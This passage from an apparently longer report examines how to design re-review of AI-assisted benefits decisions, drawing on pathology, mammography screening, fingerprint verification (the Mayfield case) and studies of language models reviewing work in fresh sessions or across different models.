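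The rule that checked only invasive diagnoses did worst. It reduced the error rate by 0.8 percentage points, to 23.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Many American laboratories have this rule, which is a threshold based on stakes, since invasive cancer is the most serious diagnosis. But pathologists rarely get invasive cancer wrong. With one reader, the error rate was 3.9% for invasive cancers and 52.2% for atypia. The rule sent 10.4% of readings to a second pathologist. If second opinions on every case remove 6.6 percentage points of error, second opinions on a random 10.4% of cases would remove about 0.7, so the rule was hardly better than random selection in this test. Elmore and colleagues point out that extra certainty about invasive cancer may still be worth having, given what treatment involves.

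Second opinions also reduced errors, though by less, on slides that the first pathologist hadn't called borderline or difficult, and on slides for which they hadn't wanted help. Errors on these slides are the real counterpart of the 40 confident errors at the benefits office. A second opinion can correct some of them, but a rule that sends only doubtful cases for re-review will miss them all.

Experience also mattered. When all the readers saw at least ten breast biopsies a week, the error rate was 14.3% with second opinions and 21.5% without. More than 34% of atypia diagnoses were still wrong under every rule.

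The overall rates overstate how often pathologists err, because the test set over-represented difficult cases; atypia alone made up 30% of it. The comparison between rules is more reliable, but it may also depend on the mix of cases, since a doubt-based rule can catch more errors when many slides are ambiguous. Hospital practice may differ from the study, where each case had only one slide and the second pathologist never saw the first diagnosis. The pathologists also worked without an AI system. If they had used one that gave the same wrong diagnoses, they could have felt more confident, and a doubt-based rule would then have caught fewer errors.

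A similar study of skin biopsies gave a less encouraging result. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) simulated second opinions in the same way with 187 pathologists and 240 lesions, again with a higher share of serious cases than usual.

| When a second pathologist reads the case | Errors, breast (Elmore and colleagues) | Errors, skin (Piepkorn and colleagues) |
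|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.7% | 47.9% |
| Only after the most serious diagnosis | 23.9% | 48.0% |
| When wanted or required by policy | 19.2% | 45.3% |
| Always | 18.1% | 44.8% |

Pathologists judged 41.6% of the skin lesion cases less serious than the reference diagnosis and 6.3% more serious. A second opinion on every case halved the overestimates, to 3.1%, but left the underestimates at 41.7%. Second readers are good at correcting unusual mistakes but poor at correcting ones that most readers make, so no trigger for re-review can do much about common mistakes if the re-reviewers are prone to them too.

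Some of the rules made the errors even more lopsided. When only diagnoses of invasive melanoma got a second opinion, overly severe diagnoses fell from 6.3% to 3.8%, but overly mild ones rose from 41.6% to 44.7%. Reviewing only severe diagnoses gives readers many chances to make a diagnosis milder and few to make it more severe. The same could happen at the benefits office if it re-reviewed only stopped claims. It would restore some payments that should have continued, but never stop one that should have ended. It would also miss the claimant with the $60 shortfall, because her payment never stopped. A trigger meant to remove bias shouldn't depend on which way the decision went, unless the office has good reason to think that most errors go that way.

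### An AI score as the trigger

The MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, used an AI system's risk score to decide which scans needed two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which most scans had only one reader.

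The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, because screening missed them or they were not yet visible. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper bound is just inside the limit of 20% more interval cancers that the researchers had set in advance, so the AI-supported method was no worse by that standard, but it may or may not have been better. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the confidence interval for the absolute difference as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

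The reduction in workload is much clearer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without, a 44% reduction. AI-supported screening also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, without a significant rise in false positives.

But MASAI doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because the AI system also marked suspicious findings on the scans. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The system gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. Scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists could see every score, and for scores from 8 to 10 they could also see the marks. They were told to recall the women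 in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues chose to show the scores because they expected radiologists to become more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones. The extra cancer detections could have come from the marks, the scores, the instructions or the triage.

The safety analysis also shows how hard it is to judge a threshold from the cases below it. Of 244 cancers found with AI support, 208 were among the 2,875 scans with a score of 10, and only six were among the 30,464 scans with scores from 1 to 7. These counts may overstate how well the scores sort scans, because only one radiologist read the low-risk scans, knowing that the AI system had rated them low. Any cancer that both the radiologist and the AI system missed would not be counted. In earlier studies of the same AI version, only 45% of interval cancers had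 a score of 10 at the previous screening, so more than half would have fallen below MASAI's threshold for a second reader.

The MASAI researchers could look for these missed cancers because they followed the women for two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. An underpayment that nobody notices doesn't turn up in a registry two years later, so a benefits office has to look for it.

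ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, tested an AI trigger more cleanly by hiding the system's output from the first readers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan, and any scan above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This rules out the AI's marks as an explanation for any improvement, although the AI system was also acting as an extra reader. The two studies shouldn't be combined into one estimate of what a trigger contributes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculates a pooled detection rate for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

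MASAI applies only partly to repeated decisions. It supports the idea that an AI score can direct scarce reviewers to the cases that need them most. However, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so the re-review was not blinded. Most women were also screened only once during the trial, so it gives little information about errors that pass from one decision to the next.

### Learned deferral

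A confidence threshold doesn't account for the skill of the person who receives the case, so it can send a doubtful claim to someone who is worse at such claims than the AI system. Learned deferral trains a model with two parts, one that predicts the answer and one that decides whether to defer the case to a person. During training, the model is penalized if it answers and is wrong, or if it defers and the person is wrong. The ideal rule is to defer whenever the person's chance of being right on the case is at least as high as the model's.

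Suppose the AI system is 70% sure of its decision on a self-employed person's claim. If the re-reviewer gets such claims right 85% of the time, the system should send her the claim. If she gets them right only 60% of the time, the system should decide the claim itself, even though its confidence is low. The rule can also send her claims the system is fairly confident about, if she is even more likely to get them right.

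People's accuracy changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly identified about 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a deferral model that accounts for how far the person is into a working session and for their recent record. They tested it on everyday images, chest X-rays and abusive tweets, mostly with simulated experts.

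On the everyday images, the simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The new model raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over one that ignored time. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance. On the chest X-rays, the average score for separating scans with a finding from scans without it rose from 0.792 to 0.836, where 1 is perfect. That gain probably overstates the method's benefit, because Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make differences between models visible.

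The model learns how well the person is doing only from the cases it defers, a weakness that matters even more for re-review. If it estimates that she is tired and stops sending her work, it gets no evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check. They also mention anchoring as one of the biases that a record of past correctness may not capture.

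Learned deferral also requires correct answers to train on. The benchmark images came with labels, but the benefits office has only its own records. If it trained the model on caseworkers' past decisions, the model would learn to classify claims like the one with the misread payslip as safe to keep. The office would first need a set of claims, including ones that looked fine, that someone had judged afresh from the original documents.

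### Random samples and mixtures

A random sample lets the office estimate the error rate across all its claims, because every claim has the same chance of selection. This requires a complete list of claims and a selection method that nobody can influence. Claims flagged by a confidence threshold can't be used for this estimate because they are unusual by design.

A random sample on its own is a poor way to find errors, as the 16 corrections from 200 re-reviews showed. It also doesn't guarantee that every claim gets re-reviewed. If the office draws 83 of its 1,000 claims each month, it does as many re-reviews as an annual schedule would require, but about 35% of claims will go a whole year without one.

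Combining a confidence threshold with a random sample loses fewer corrections than one might expect. Suppose the office moves 50 of its 200 re-reviews from the flagged claims to a random sample of the other 800. If it picks the remaining 150 at random from the 200 flagged claims, they contain about 45 errors, of which the re-reviewer corrects 36. The 50 unflagged claims contain two or three errors, of which she corrects about two. The total falls from 48 corrections to 38, but the office can now estimate the error rate among the unflagged claims. Two errors found in 50 claims is 4%, and since she catches only 80% of errors, the estimate becomes 5%, or 40 errors among the 800.

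One month's estimate is very rough. The re-reviewer has about a one-in-eight chance of finding no errors in the 50 claims. If she finds two, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 17%. If she still found errors in 4% of claims after a year and 600 re-reviews, the range would narrow to roughly 3% to 7%, provided that the true rate had stayed stable. The adjustment also assumes that the office knows she catches 80%. The estimate would leave out errors that she and the caseworker both make, however many claims she re-reviewed.

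The office could also combine the threshold with an annual schedule. If 83 of the 200 re-reviews went to scheduled claims and 117 to flagged ones, the re-reviewer would correct about 35 errors in the first month, and no claim would wait longer than a year. If the office put the schedule in random order, each month's scheduled claims would also be a random sample. This looks like the best of the mixtures for decisions that repeat, because the harm from a confident error depends mainly on how long it lasts. An office that makes each decision only once doesn't need the schedule and could use more of its re-reviews on flagged cases.

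SSA has faced this choice for decades. It uses a statistical model to estimate who is likely to have improved medically, and gives those people a full medical review. The others receive a questionnaire, which may lead to a full review. According to SSA, the model's main variables are age, time on benefits, type of impairment and the number of earlier full reviews, and the agency periodically re-estimates the model. But if nearly all the full reviews go to people with high scores, the agency will have little data on everyone else to use in re-estimating it. The model is also designed to identify people whose benefits might end, so it is a one-directional trigger, like the rules that checked only severe diagnoses.

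GAO's *Social Security Disability* recommended that SSA also review a random sample of all the other beneficiaries. SSA didn't know which kind of review suited people with middling scores, and GAO thought random samples would help settle this. SSA disagreed, arguing that its profiles already identified the cases with the most potential for savings, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. SSA's argument is reasonable if the aim is to save as much money as possible per review, but it doesn't answer GAO's concern, because savings from people with high scores aren't evidence about the people the model passes over. In a later follow-up, GAO accepted that SSA's ongoing integrity reviews would help address its concern about who received a questionnaire and who received a full review.

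Reviewers also need to analyse the errors they find in a sample and look for similar ones in the remaining cases. In 2016 GAO found that SSA checked the quality of a sample of its completed disability reviews but didn't comprehensively analyse and report the errors. At the benefits office, correcting the two confident errors in a sample of 50 claims would leave the other 38 confident errors in place until someone searched the remaining claims for the same mistakes.

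## Who re-reviews and what they are shown

A trigger only sends the claim to a re-reviewer, who may also misread the bonus on the payslip as regular pay and confirm the caseworker's mistake. Offices try to prevent this by choosing someone independent, but "independent" can mean three things.

A re-reviewer has independence of interest if she has no stake in the earlier decision and does not report to the person who made it. She has independence of information if she forms her view without seeing the earlier decision or the AI output, which is what blinding is for. She has independence of error if she tends to make mistakes on different claims than the caseworker does.

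The office can arrange independence of interest by picking a re-reviewer from another team, and independence of information by changing what her screen shows. It can't arrange independence of error as directly, although that determines how many mistakes she catches. Suppose the payslip lists the bonus as "additional pay", with nothing to show that it was a one-off. A re-reviewer in another city who has never met the caseworker and can't see her decision could easily make the same mistake, because both of them relied on the same payslip.

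### How often two people miss the same error

A short formula shows how much this matters. Let *e1* be the share of errors that the caseworker misses, *e2* the share that the re-reviewer misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. Then:

chance that both miss = *e1* × *e2* + *r* × √(*e1*(1 − *e1*) × *e2*(1 − *e2*))

If the two people's mistakes are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the chance that both miss an error is *e1* × *e2*. The rest of the formula adds the double misses that occur because they tend to fail on the same claims. If each person misses 20% of errors, the product is 4% and the square root is 16%.

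| Correlation *r* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that both miss | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| Share of the caseworker's misses that the re-reviewer catches | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The earlier threshold calculations assumed that the re-reviewer catches 80% of the errors in front of her. If she misses 20% of errors in general, she will catch 80% of these only if *r* is 0. At *r* = 0.5, she would correct 24 of the 60 errors in the 200 flagged claims, rather than 48.

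Two people's misses can be correlated without any contact between them, simply because some claims are harder than others, so physically separating the re-reviewer from the first reviewer doesn't remove this correlation. Suppose everyone spots half the errors, and each person independently misses 40% of the other, subtler half. Each person then misses 20% of all errors. Both miss 16% of the subtle errors, which is 8% of all errors, so the correlation *r* between their misses is 0.25.

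A more skilled re-reviewer helps, and so does one who makes different mistakes. Starting from *r* = 0.5, the office could cut double misses from 12% to 8% either by halving the re-reviewer's miss rate to 10% or by halving *r* to 0.25. Organisations tend to look for skill, probably because they can see it on a CV.

To estimate *r*, the office could plant errors in test claims. If caseworkers and re-reviewers each missed 20 of 100 planted errors, and 12 of those were the same errors, *r* would be 0.5. Counting disagreements in ordinary work wouldn't reveal the errors that both groups missed. However, the office can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

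### Blind readers who share their mistakes

The skin biopsy simulation by Piepkorn and colleagues is close to a pure test of whether the other two kinds of independence are enough. The pathologists read the slides separately, didn't see one another's diagnoses and had no reason to defend them. But second opinions on every case lowered the overall error rate by only about three percentage points and didn't change how often diagnoses were too mild.

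Shared error would produce this result, because in effect the majority of three pathologists decided each case. If 30% of pathologists would rate a lesion as milder than it is, a majority of three will do so about 22% of the time, but if 70% would, the majority will do so about 78% of the time. In a test with plenty of both kinds of lesion, the improvement on the first kind can cancel the added error on the second.

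The figures for separate diagnoses differ in the direction expected from this arithmetic. Single pathologists rated moderately abnormal moles too mild 62.8% of the time, and with second opinions this rate rose to 65.8%. For the thicker invasive melanomas, which most pathologists diagnosed correctly, the rate fell from 27.9% to 26.0%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Second opinions increased agreement between diagnoses more than they increased accuracy. Two pathologists working alone gave a case the same diagnosis 54.8% of the time, while two diagnoses that each included second opinions matched 64.3% of the time. Accuracy rose by three percentage points. A benefits office that judged its re-review by how often reviewers agreed would greatly overestimate how well it was working.

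The choice of reader made more difference. General pathologists working alone were wrong in 52.8% of cases. The error rate was 50.1% when other general pathologists gave the second and third opinions, and 40.7% when dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin, gave them. With dermatopathologists, the overly mild diagnoses fell too, from 46.7% to 37.4%.

Most of the gain seems to have come from replacing weaker judgements with better ones, and little from combining different points of view. A dermatopathologist working alone was wrong in 40.5% of cases, and a general pathologist with two specialists in reserve was no more accurate. The result may therefore be only weak evidence for choosing re-reviewers with different training. An office with a few caseworkers who are much better at self-employed claims might do better to give them those claims from the start.

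Blind second opinions helped more in the breast biopsy simulation, so the amount of shared error varies with the task. If every caseworker sees the same AI recommendation, their mistakes may overlap more than the pathologists' did. Using a second AI system for the re-review might not help, because AI models also make correlated errors.

For the payslip, the most promising way to lower *r* is probably to give the re-reviewer different evidence. A bank statement for February would show that the bonus didn't recur, however the employer had labelled it. The re-reviewer could also phone the employer. Either would help even if she reads payslips the same way the caseworker does.

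### What blinding changes in breast screening

Blinding re-reviewers to the original decision may stop them from copying its mistakes, even if it can't guarantee that their own mistakes will be different. The largest test of this comes from breast screening, where some programmes show the second reader the first reader's decision and others hide it.

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) found only one earlier study of a screening programme that directly compared blinded and unblinded second reading. In that study, Klompenhouwer and colleagues followed 87,487 mammograms in the south of the Netherlands, where the two methods alternated from month to month. Screening found 83% of cancers with blinding and 76% without, counting cancers that came to light over the next two years in the total.

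The drawback was 4.4 more recalls for further tests per 1,000 women, which would find 0.9 more cancers. About one extra recall in five found a cancer, roughly the same as for recalls in general. Taken alone, the rise in cancers found at screening could have been due to chance. The sensitivity result is firmer because it also reflects a drop in cancers that appeared after a clear screen.

Cooper and colleagues analysed data from 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. For about a third of the women, the screening software hid the first reader's opinion from the second reader and showed only the word "Entered". In their statistical model, for women at their first screening, second readers agreed with a first reader's decision to recall 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% when they could not. When the first reader had decided against recall, second readers recalled the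 woman about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see that decision. Second readers who saw the first opinion seem to have copied some decisions to recall, but not decisions against it.

Blinding had no clear effect on the number of cancers found (8.8 per 1,000 women with blinding and 8.6 without). Sensitivity was almost identical, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. But blinding was associated with fewer recalls (3.96% of women compared with 4.16%), and a slightly larger share of the recalled women had cancer.

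The rules for handling disagreements explain part of the difference between the countries. In the Dutch programme, a woman went for tests if either reader wanted to recall her, so more disagreement meant more recalls and more chances to find a cancer. In England, a third reader or a group settled disagreements, so an unblinded reader who copied a colleague's recall prevented an arbitration that might have spared the woman unnecessary tests.

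The Dutch team later checked this by asking a third reader to settle its disputed cases. With arbitration, the recall rate was slightly lower with blinding (2.2%) than without (2.3%), much like the English pattern. Sensitivity was still higher with blinding (76% compared with 72.7%), though this difference could be due to chance.

Arbitration can't be the whole explanation. Under the Dutch rule, a second reader could change the outcome only by recalling a woman whom the first reader had cleared. Unless the first readers also behaved differently, blinded Dutch second readers must have done this more often than unblinded ones, which was not the case in England. Perhaps Dutch readers who could see that the first reader had cleared a woman hesitated to recall her, knowing that nobody would check their decision before she received a letter.

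The English comparison also has a weakness, noted by Cooper and colleagues. First readers had no earlier decision to see, yet they too recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded. This may be because centres that used blinding had more experienced staff or different patients. However, the six centres that used both arrangements showed a similar drop in recalls.

For the benefits office, the distinction between alarms and all-clears matters more than the averages. A renewed claim resembles an all-clear, since renewal is routine and nobody has raised a concern. The English evidence suggests that seeing the earlier renewal might hardly influence a re-reviewer, but the Dutch evidence suggests it might stop her from raising a concern of her own. A stopped payment is more like a recall, and both the English data and common sense suggest hiding that decision from her. These findings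 may not carry over to the benefits office, because the screening readers judged an image with no AI recommendation beside it, and none of them was the thirteenth person to approve the same figure.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, the often smudged mark left at a crime scene, with a clear print from a known person. If an examiner declares a match, another examiner normally verifies it. Under blind verification, the verifier doesn't know what the first examiner concluded. The FBI didn't use blind verification in 2004, when it wrongly connected an American lawyer to a terrorist attack.

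After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid, Spanish police sent the FBI images of prints from a bag of detonators. A computer search returned 20 candidates whose prints shared features with them, according to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland. An FBI examiner declared a match, a retired examiner on contract verified it, and their unit chief agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Analysts Faulted in Arrest of Portland Lawyer*. Spanish police found that the print belonged to another man, Ouhnane Daoud.

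The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) later compared the FBI's markings with Daoud's print. Five of the 15 matching features the examiner had charted didn't exist on Daoud's finger, and the OIG found little or no support for them in the latent print. The examiner hadn't marked any of the five before he saw Mayfield's print. He had apparently read them into the latent print from Mayfield's, which the OIG calls circular reasoning.

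The computer search made a false identification more likely. It looked for the closest resemblance among the prints of more than 47 million people, so when the right person wasn't in the database, it returned the people whose prints were most likely to fool an examiner. A fingerprint examiner told the OIG that he had met 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one began with a computer search. He didn't say how many correct identifications began the same way, so his figures don't give an error rate. A re-reviewer of AI-assisted decisions faces a similar problem, because the AI system's mistakes that get past a caseworker will tend to be the plausible ones.

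The case also shows that independence of interest can achieve little. The verifier didn't depend on the first examiner for assignments or promotion. A court then appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, who had no career at the FBI to protect. He examined the print and agreed with the match. But both men knew the FBI's conclusion before they started, and Moses later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

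Investigators disagreed about how much that knowledge mattered. An international panel of fingerprint experts thought it had tainted the later examinations, and the unit chief admitted that it had biased his own. The OIG didn't find enough evidence that it had swayed the verifier, who declined an interview and had left no notes. The OIG put more weight on the resemblance between the prints, which shared up to ten features in a similar arrangement. If the OIG is right, a blind verifier might have made the same error.

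At the laboratory, a verifier who disagreed with the first examiner had to take the dispute to a supervisor, which implied that a colleague had made a mistake. The unit chief couldn't remember settling any such dispute since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications in that time. That record could reflect careful first examiners or verifiers who were reluctant to disagree. The OIG recommended blind verification with what it called decoy non-matches, so that verifiers couldn't assume every pair was a match.

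Firearms examiners provide more direct evidence of deference. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, a critique of how forensic laboratories test themselves, describes a European study of real casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner was blind. For example, if unblinded examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, blinded ones would disagree in about 9%. The effect was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. The result doesn't show who was right, but a gap that large is hard to explain without some deference. It suggests that a benefits office shouldn't ask a junior caseworker to re-review claims decided by a supervisor unless it hides who decided them.

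### How often fingerprint examiners share an error

After the Mayfield case, an FBI review committee called for a proper test of examiners' accuracy. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011) reports the first large test, in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints without seeing anyone else's answers. The pairs from different people came from searches of the FBI's database, so they included the kind of close resemblance that had misled the FBI in the Mayfield case.

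Examiners declared a false match in six of 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1%, and no two examiners made the same one. In this test, a blind second examiner would have disagreed with every false match. But six errors are too few to show that examiners never make the same error, and in the Mayfield case four people did.

The opposite mistake, wrongly ruling out a true match, was much more common. Examiners made it in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of them made it at least once. Some pairs misled many examiners, and the study estimated that two examiners working blind would both wrongly rule out a match 0.85% of the time, more often than if their errors were unrelated. Many laboratories don't verify exclusions, so their second examiners check the decisions that are least often wrong. These laboratories focus on matches because a false match can send an innocent person to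 prison.

A follow-up study allows a rough estimate of *r*. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later, without telling them that they had already seen the pairs. In the original test, this group had wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. Ulery and colleagues estimated that another examiner would repeat 19% of those errors, so both would be wrong on 1.7% of true matches. If examiners' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.8%. With these figures, the formula gives an *r* of about 0.11.

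This is much better than the skin biopsies would suggest. At *r* = 0.11, a re-reviewer who misses 20% of errors would catch about 71% of those made by an equally accurate caseworker. Fingerprints may be well suited to re-review, because many of the examiners' misses seem to have been slips or close calls rather than mistakes that any examiner would make on the same print.

Ulery and colleagues also had examiners re-examine prints they had already judged. Examiners repeated 30% of their own wrong exclusions, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.23, and caught the other 70%. A different examiner would have caught an estimated 81%. That supports using someone new to the case, though the advantage is smaller than one might expect. Part of the advantage arose because a few error-prone examiners made a large share of the errors, so a colleague chosen at random was likely to be more accurate.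 The examiners also had seven months to forget the prints, much longer than a caseworker who renewed the claim last month.

"Caught" here includes any second answer that didn't repeat the error, even if it wasn't correct. When examiners re-examined 226 of their own wrong exclusions, they found the true match in 47 and decided the prints were inconclusive in another 111. At the benefits office, a re-reviewer who writes "income unclear" has noticed a problem, but somebody still has to find the right figure.

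### Judging the evidence first and seeing the history later

A good objection to blinding is that the history of a case often contains information the re-reviewer needs. Radiologists, for instance, find mammograms harder to read without earlier ones for comparison. At the benefits office, the file might contain a note of a phone call in which the employer confirmed that the "additional pay" comes every month. A re-reviewer who didn't see the note would raise the payment by $60 and reverse a correct decision.

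One partial solution is to show re-reviewers the evidence and hide earlier conclusions. Working blind hid only a colleague's opinion from English second readers. Evidence and conclusions are harder to separate in a case file, because a note such as "regular bonus confirmed" may record what the employer said or what the caseworker assumed.

Under staged disclosure, the re-reviewer first sees only the original evidence: the claim form, payslips and bank statements. Her screen leaves out the payment amount, the typed income figure, the AI output, the earlier decisions and the reason the claim came to her. She records her own income figure, her decision, how sure she is and which documents she relied on. The software locks that record before showing her the history and the AI recommendation. If she then changes her decision, the software keeps both versions and prompts her to explain why.

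Suppose a re-reviewer calculates a payment $60 higher than the current one, then reads the case history. If it contains a note of the employer's phone call, she has learned a new fact and should probably change her answer. If it contains only a recommendation and several approvals based on the same typed figure, she has learned only what other people concluded, and she has no reason to change her answer unless they had evidence she lacks.

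The Mayfield records give this order some support, because the FBI examiner had partly recorded his judgement before the comparison. He had coded seven features of the latent print for the computer search, and six of them were among the 15 he later charted. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed four of the six from a fork to a ridge ending, or the other way round. Comparison with Daoud's print shows that three of those changes introduced errors and one corrected an error. Four changes prove little, but they could be counted only because he had coded the features beforehand.

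A re-reviewer who records her own judgement first can still be swayed by what she sees next. In the tumour-cell experiment, pathology experts had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, but they still moved a long way towards the AI system's figure when they saw it. The office should therefore keep the blind answers and check how often re-reviewers abandon them. If they usually switch to the AI recommendation without citing a new fact, showing them the recommendation is undoing the effect of the blind review.

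The trigger for a re-review can also suggest the answer to the re-reviewer. If the office re-reviewed only stopped payments, she would know the earlier decision before she opened the file. If it sent her only claims with low confidence scores, she would expect to find errors and might see some that weren't there. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* similarly notes that verification is blind only if verifiers receive a mixture of conclusions. The mixed workload from the previous section helps because the office can shuffle the 83 scheduled claims with the 117 flagged ones and leave off the labels.

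Some clues to the earlier decisions will still reach the re-reviewer. A claimant's letter may complain that her payment fell by $60, and in the English screening programme a determined reader could find a colleague's decision in the paper notes. Cooper and colleagues thought this was rare because the readers had so little time. A re-reviewer with an afternoon for one claim might well look for the earlier decisions, so the office should withhold them until she has made her own decision final.

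## Whether an AI system can be the independent reviewer

A language model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. The benefits office could therefore get a reviewer with no memory of a claim by starting a new conversation, at far less than the cost of a second caseworker. However, this reviewer might make the same mistakes as the AI system that recommended the payment.

The office could try to get independence from a fresh session of the same model, another company's model, or repeated rounds of review. A fresh session removes the influence of the conversation that produced the work. Another model may also have different tendencies from its training. Repeated rounds give more chances to notice an error but don't necessarily bring a new perspective. Researchers have tested all three, though mostly on code, documents and exam questions rather than decisions about people.

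### The same model in a fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, first published in March, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model then reviewed each piece under four conditions: in the original session, a second time in that session, in a new session that included the original request, and in a new session that showed only the finished work. Three runs per piece under each condition gave 360 reviews.

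Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model reported an average of 4.5 problems per fresh session, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. Its precision was therefore 31% and its recall 28%, for an F1 of about 29%. A reviewer who flags everything has high recall but low precision, so F1 stays low.

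In the first version of the paper, fresh sessions scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session scored 24.6%, a significant difference (p = 0.008). Song concluded that separating review from production improves the review. In October, Song reanalysed the same reviews in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) and got 28.6% for fresh sessions and 27.1% for the original session. A gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). Both comparisons involve a single model, so neither is evidence about adding a second.

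The two accounts differ partly because Song dropped some of the data. In the third run of original-session reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. That run scored only 19.4%, and dropping it raised the original-session average. The accounts also differ because the March test used only the first run, in which fresh sessions scored 37.2% and original sessions 25.7%. In the second run, original sessions scored higher, at 28.6% to 25.0%.

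Song has since revised the March paper and kept a narrower claim, that a review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%. This difference holds across the runs, so an office that wants a second AI review should open a new session for it. Even this comparison may partly reflect language, because the fresh sessions mostly reviewed in English and the others in Korean.

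Song's design also differs from a re-review. In the fresh session, the model saw the finished work but not the conversation. At the benefits office, this would mean showing the reviewer the caseworker's decision and asking what is wrong with it. Song did not test staged disclosure, in which the model would work out the payment from the original documents before it saw the current payment.

### Repeated rounds

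A second March paper, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), tested whether more rounds of review help. It reused the 30 pieces of work and compared a single fresh review with several two-round versions. In the fullest version, the reviewer asked questions, a separate session answered them, and another new session reviewed the work again with access to the answers.

The second round raised false positives by 62%, from 5.2 to 8.5 per piece, while planted errors found rose from 2.6 to 3.0. F1 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. The round added about nine false findings for every new real one, and in half the pieces it found no new planted error. Song thinks a model asked to find more problems will report doubtful ones once it has run out of obvious errors.

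Song's October paper repeats the 62% figure but describes it as an increase "without improving recall" and attributes it to repeating the review in one session. In the March data, however, each round ran in its own session, and the extra round raised recall from 53% to 61%, though with many more false alarms. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a benefits office might accept several false alarms to find one claimant who is losing $60 a month.

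The version closest to a re-review, in which the second session knew nothing about the first, scored lowest, at 26.3%. Part of the reason is that Song pooled the two lists of findings and counted an error found twice as a loss of precision. Removing the duplicates raises precision to about 24%, still below the 34% for a single review. Pooling also discards useful information about which errors both reviews found. When Song ran three fresh reviews in parallel and kept only findings that at least two of them made, F1 was 39.3%, the best result in the experiment, though only slightly better than one review.

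Some false alarms would appear even if the model had no tendency to over-report problems. Suppose 100 of the office's 1,000 claims are wrong, and an AI re-reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly questions 5% of the sound claims. The first round produces 80 real findings and 45 false alarms. Once the office has corrected the 80 errors, a second round produces 49 false alarms and at most about 16 real findings, probably fewer because the model has already missed the remaining errors once.

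### What a second model added

Song's October paper adds tests of three other models as reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together with the earlier reviews, this made 900 sessions. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3%, but its difference from a fresh session of Claude (28.6%) could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%.

Using two different models caught more errors than using the same model twice. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 95% confidence interval for this 14-point difference runs from about 7 to 22 percentage points.

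Much of this gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from diversity. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A better reviewer also accounted for much of the gain when dermatopathologists gave second opinions on skin biopsies. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage only to 58.0%.

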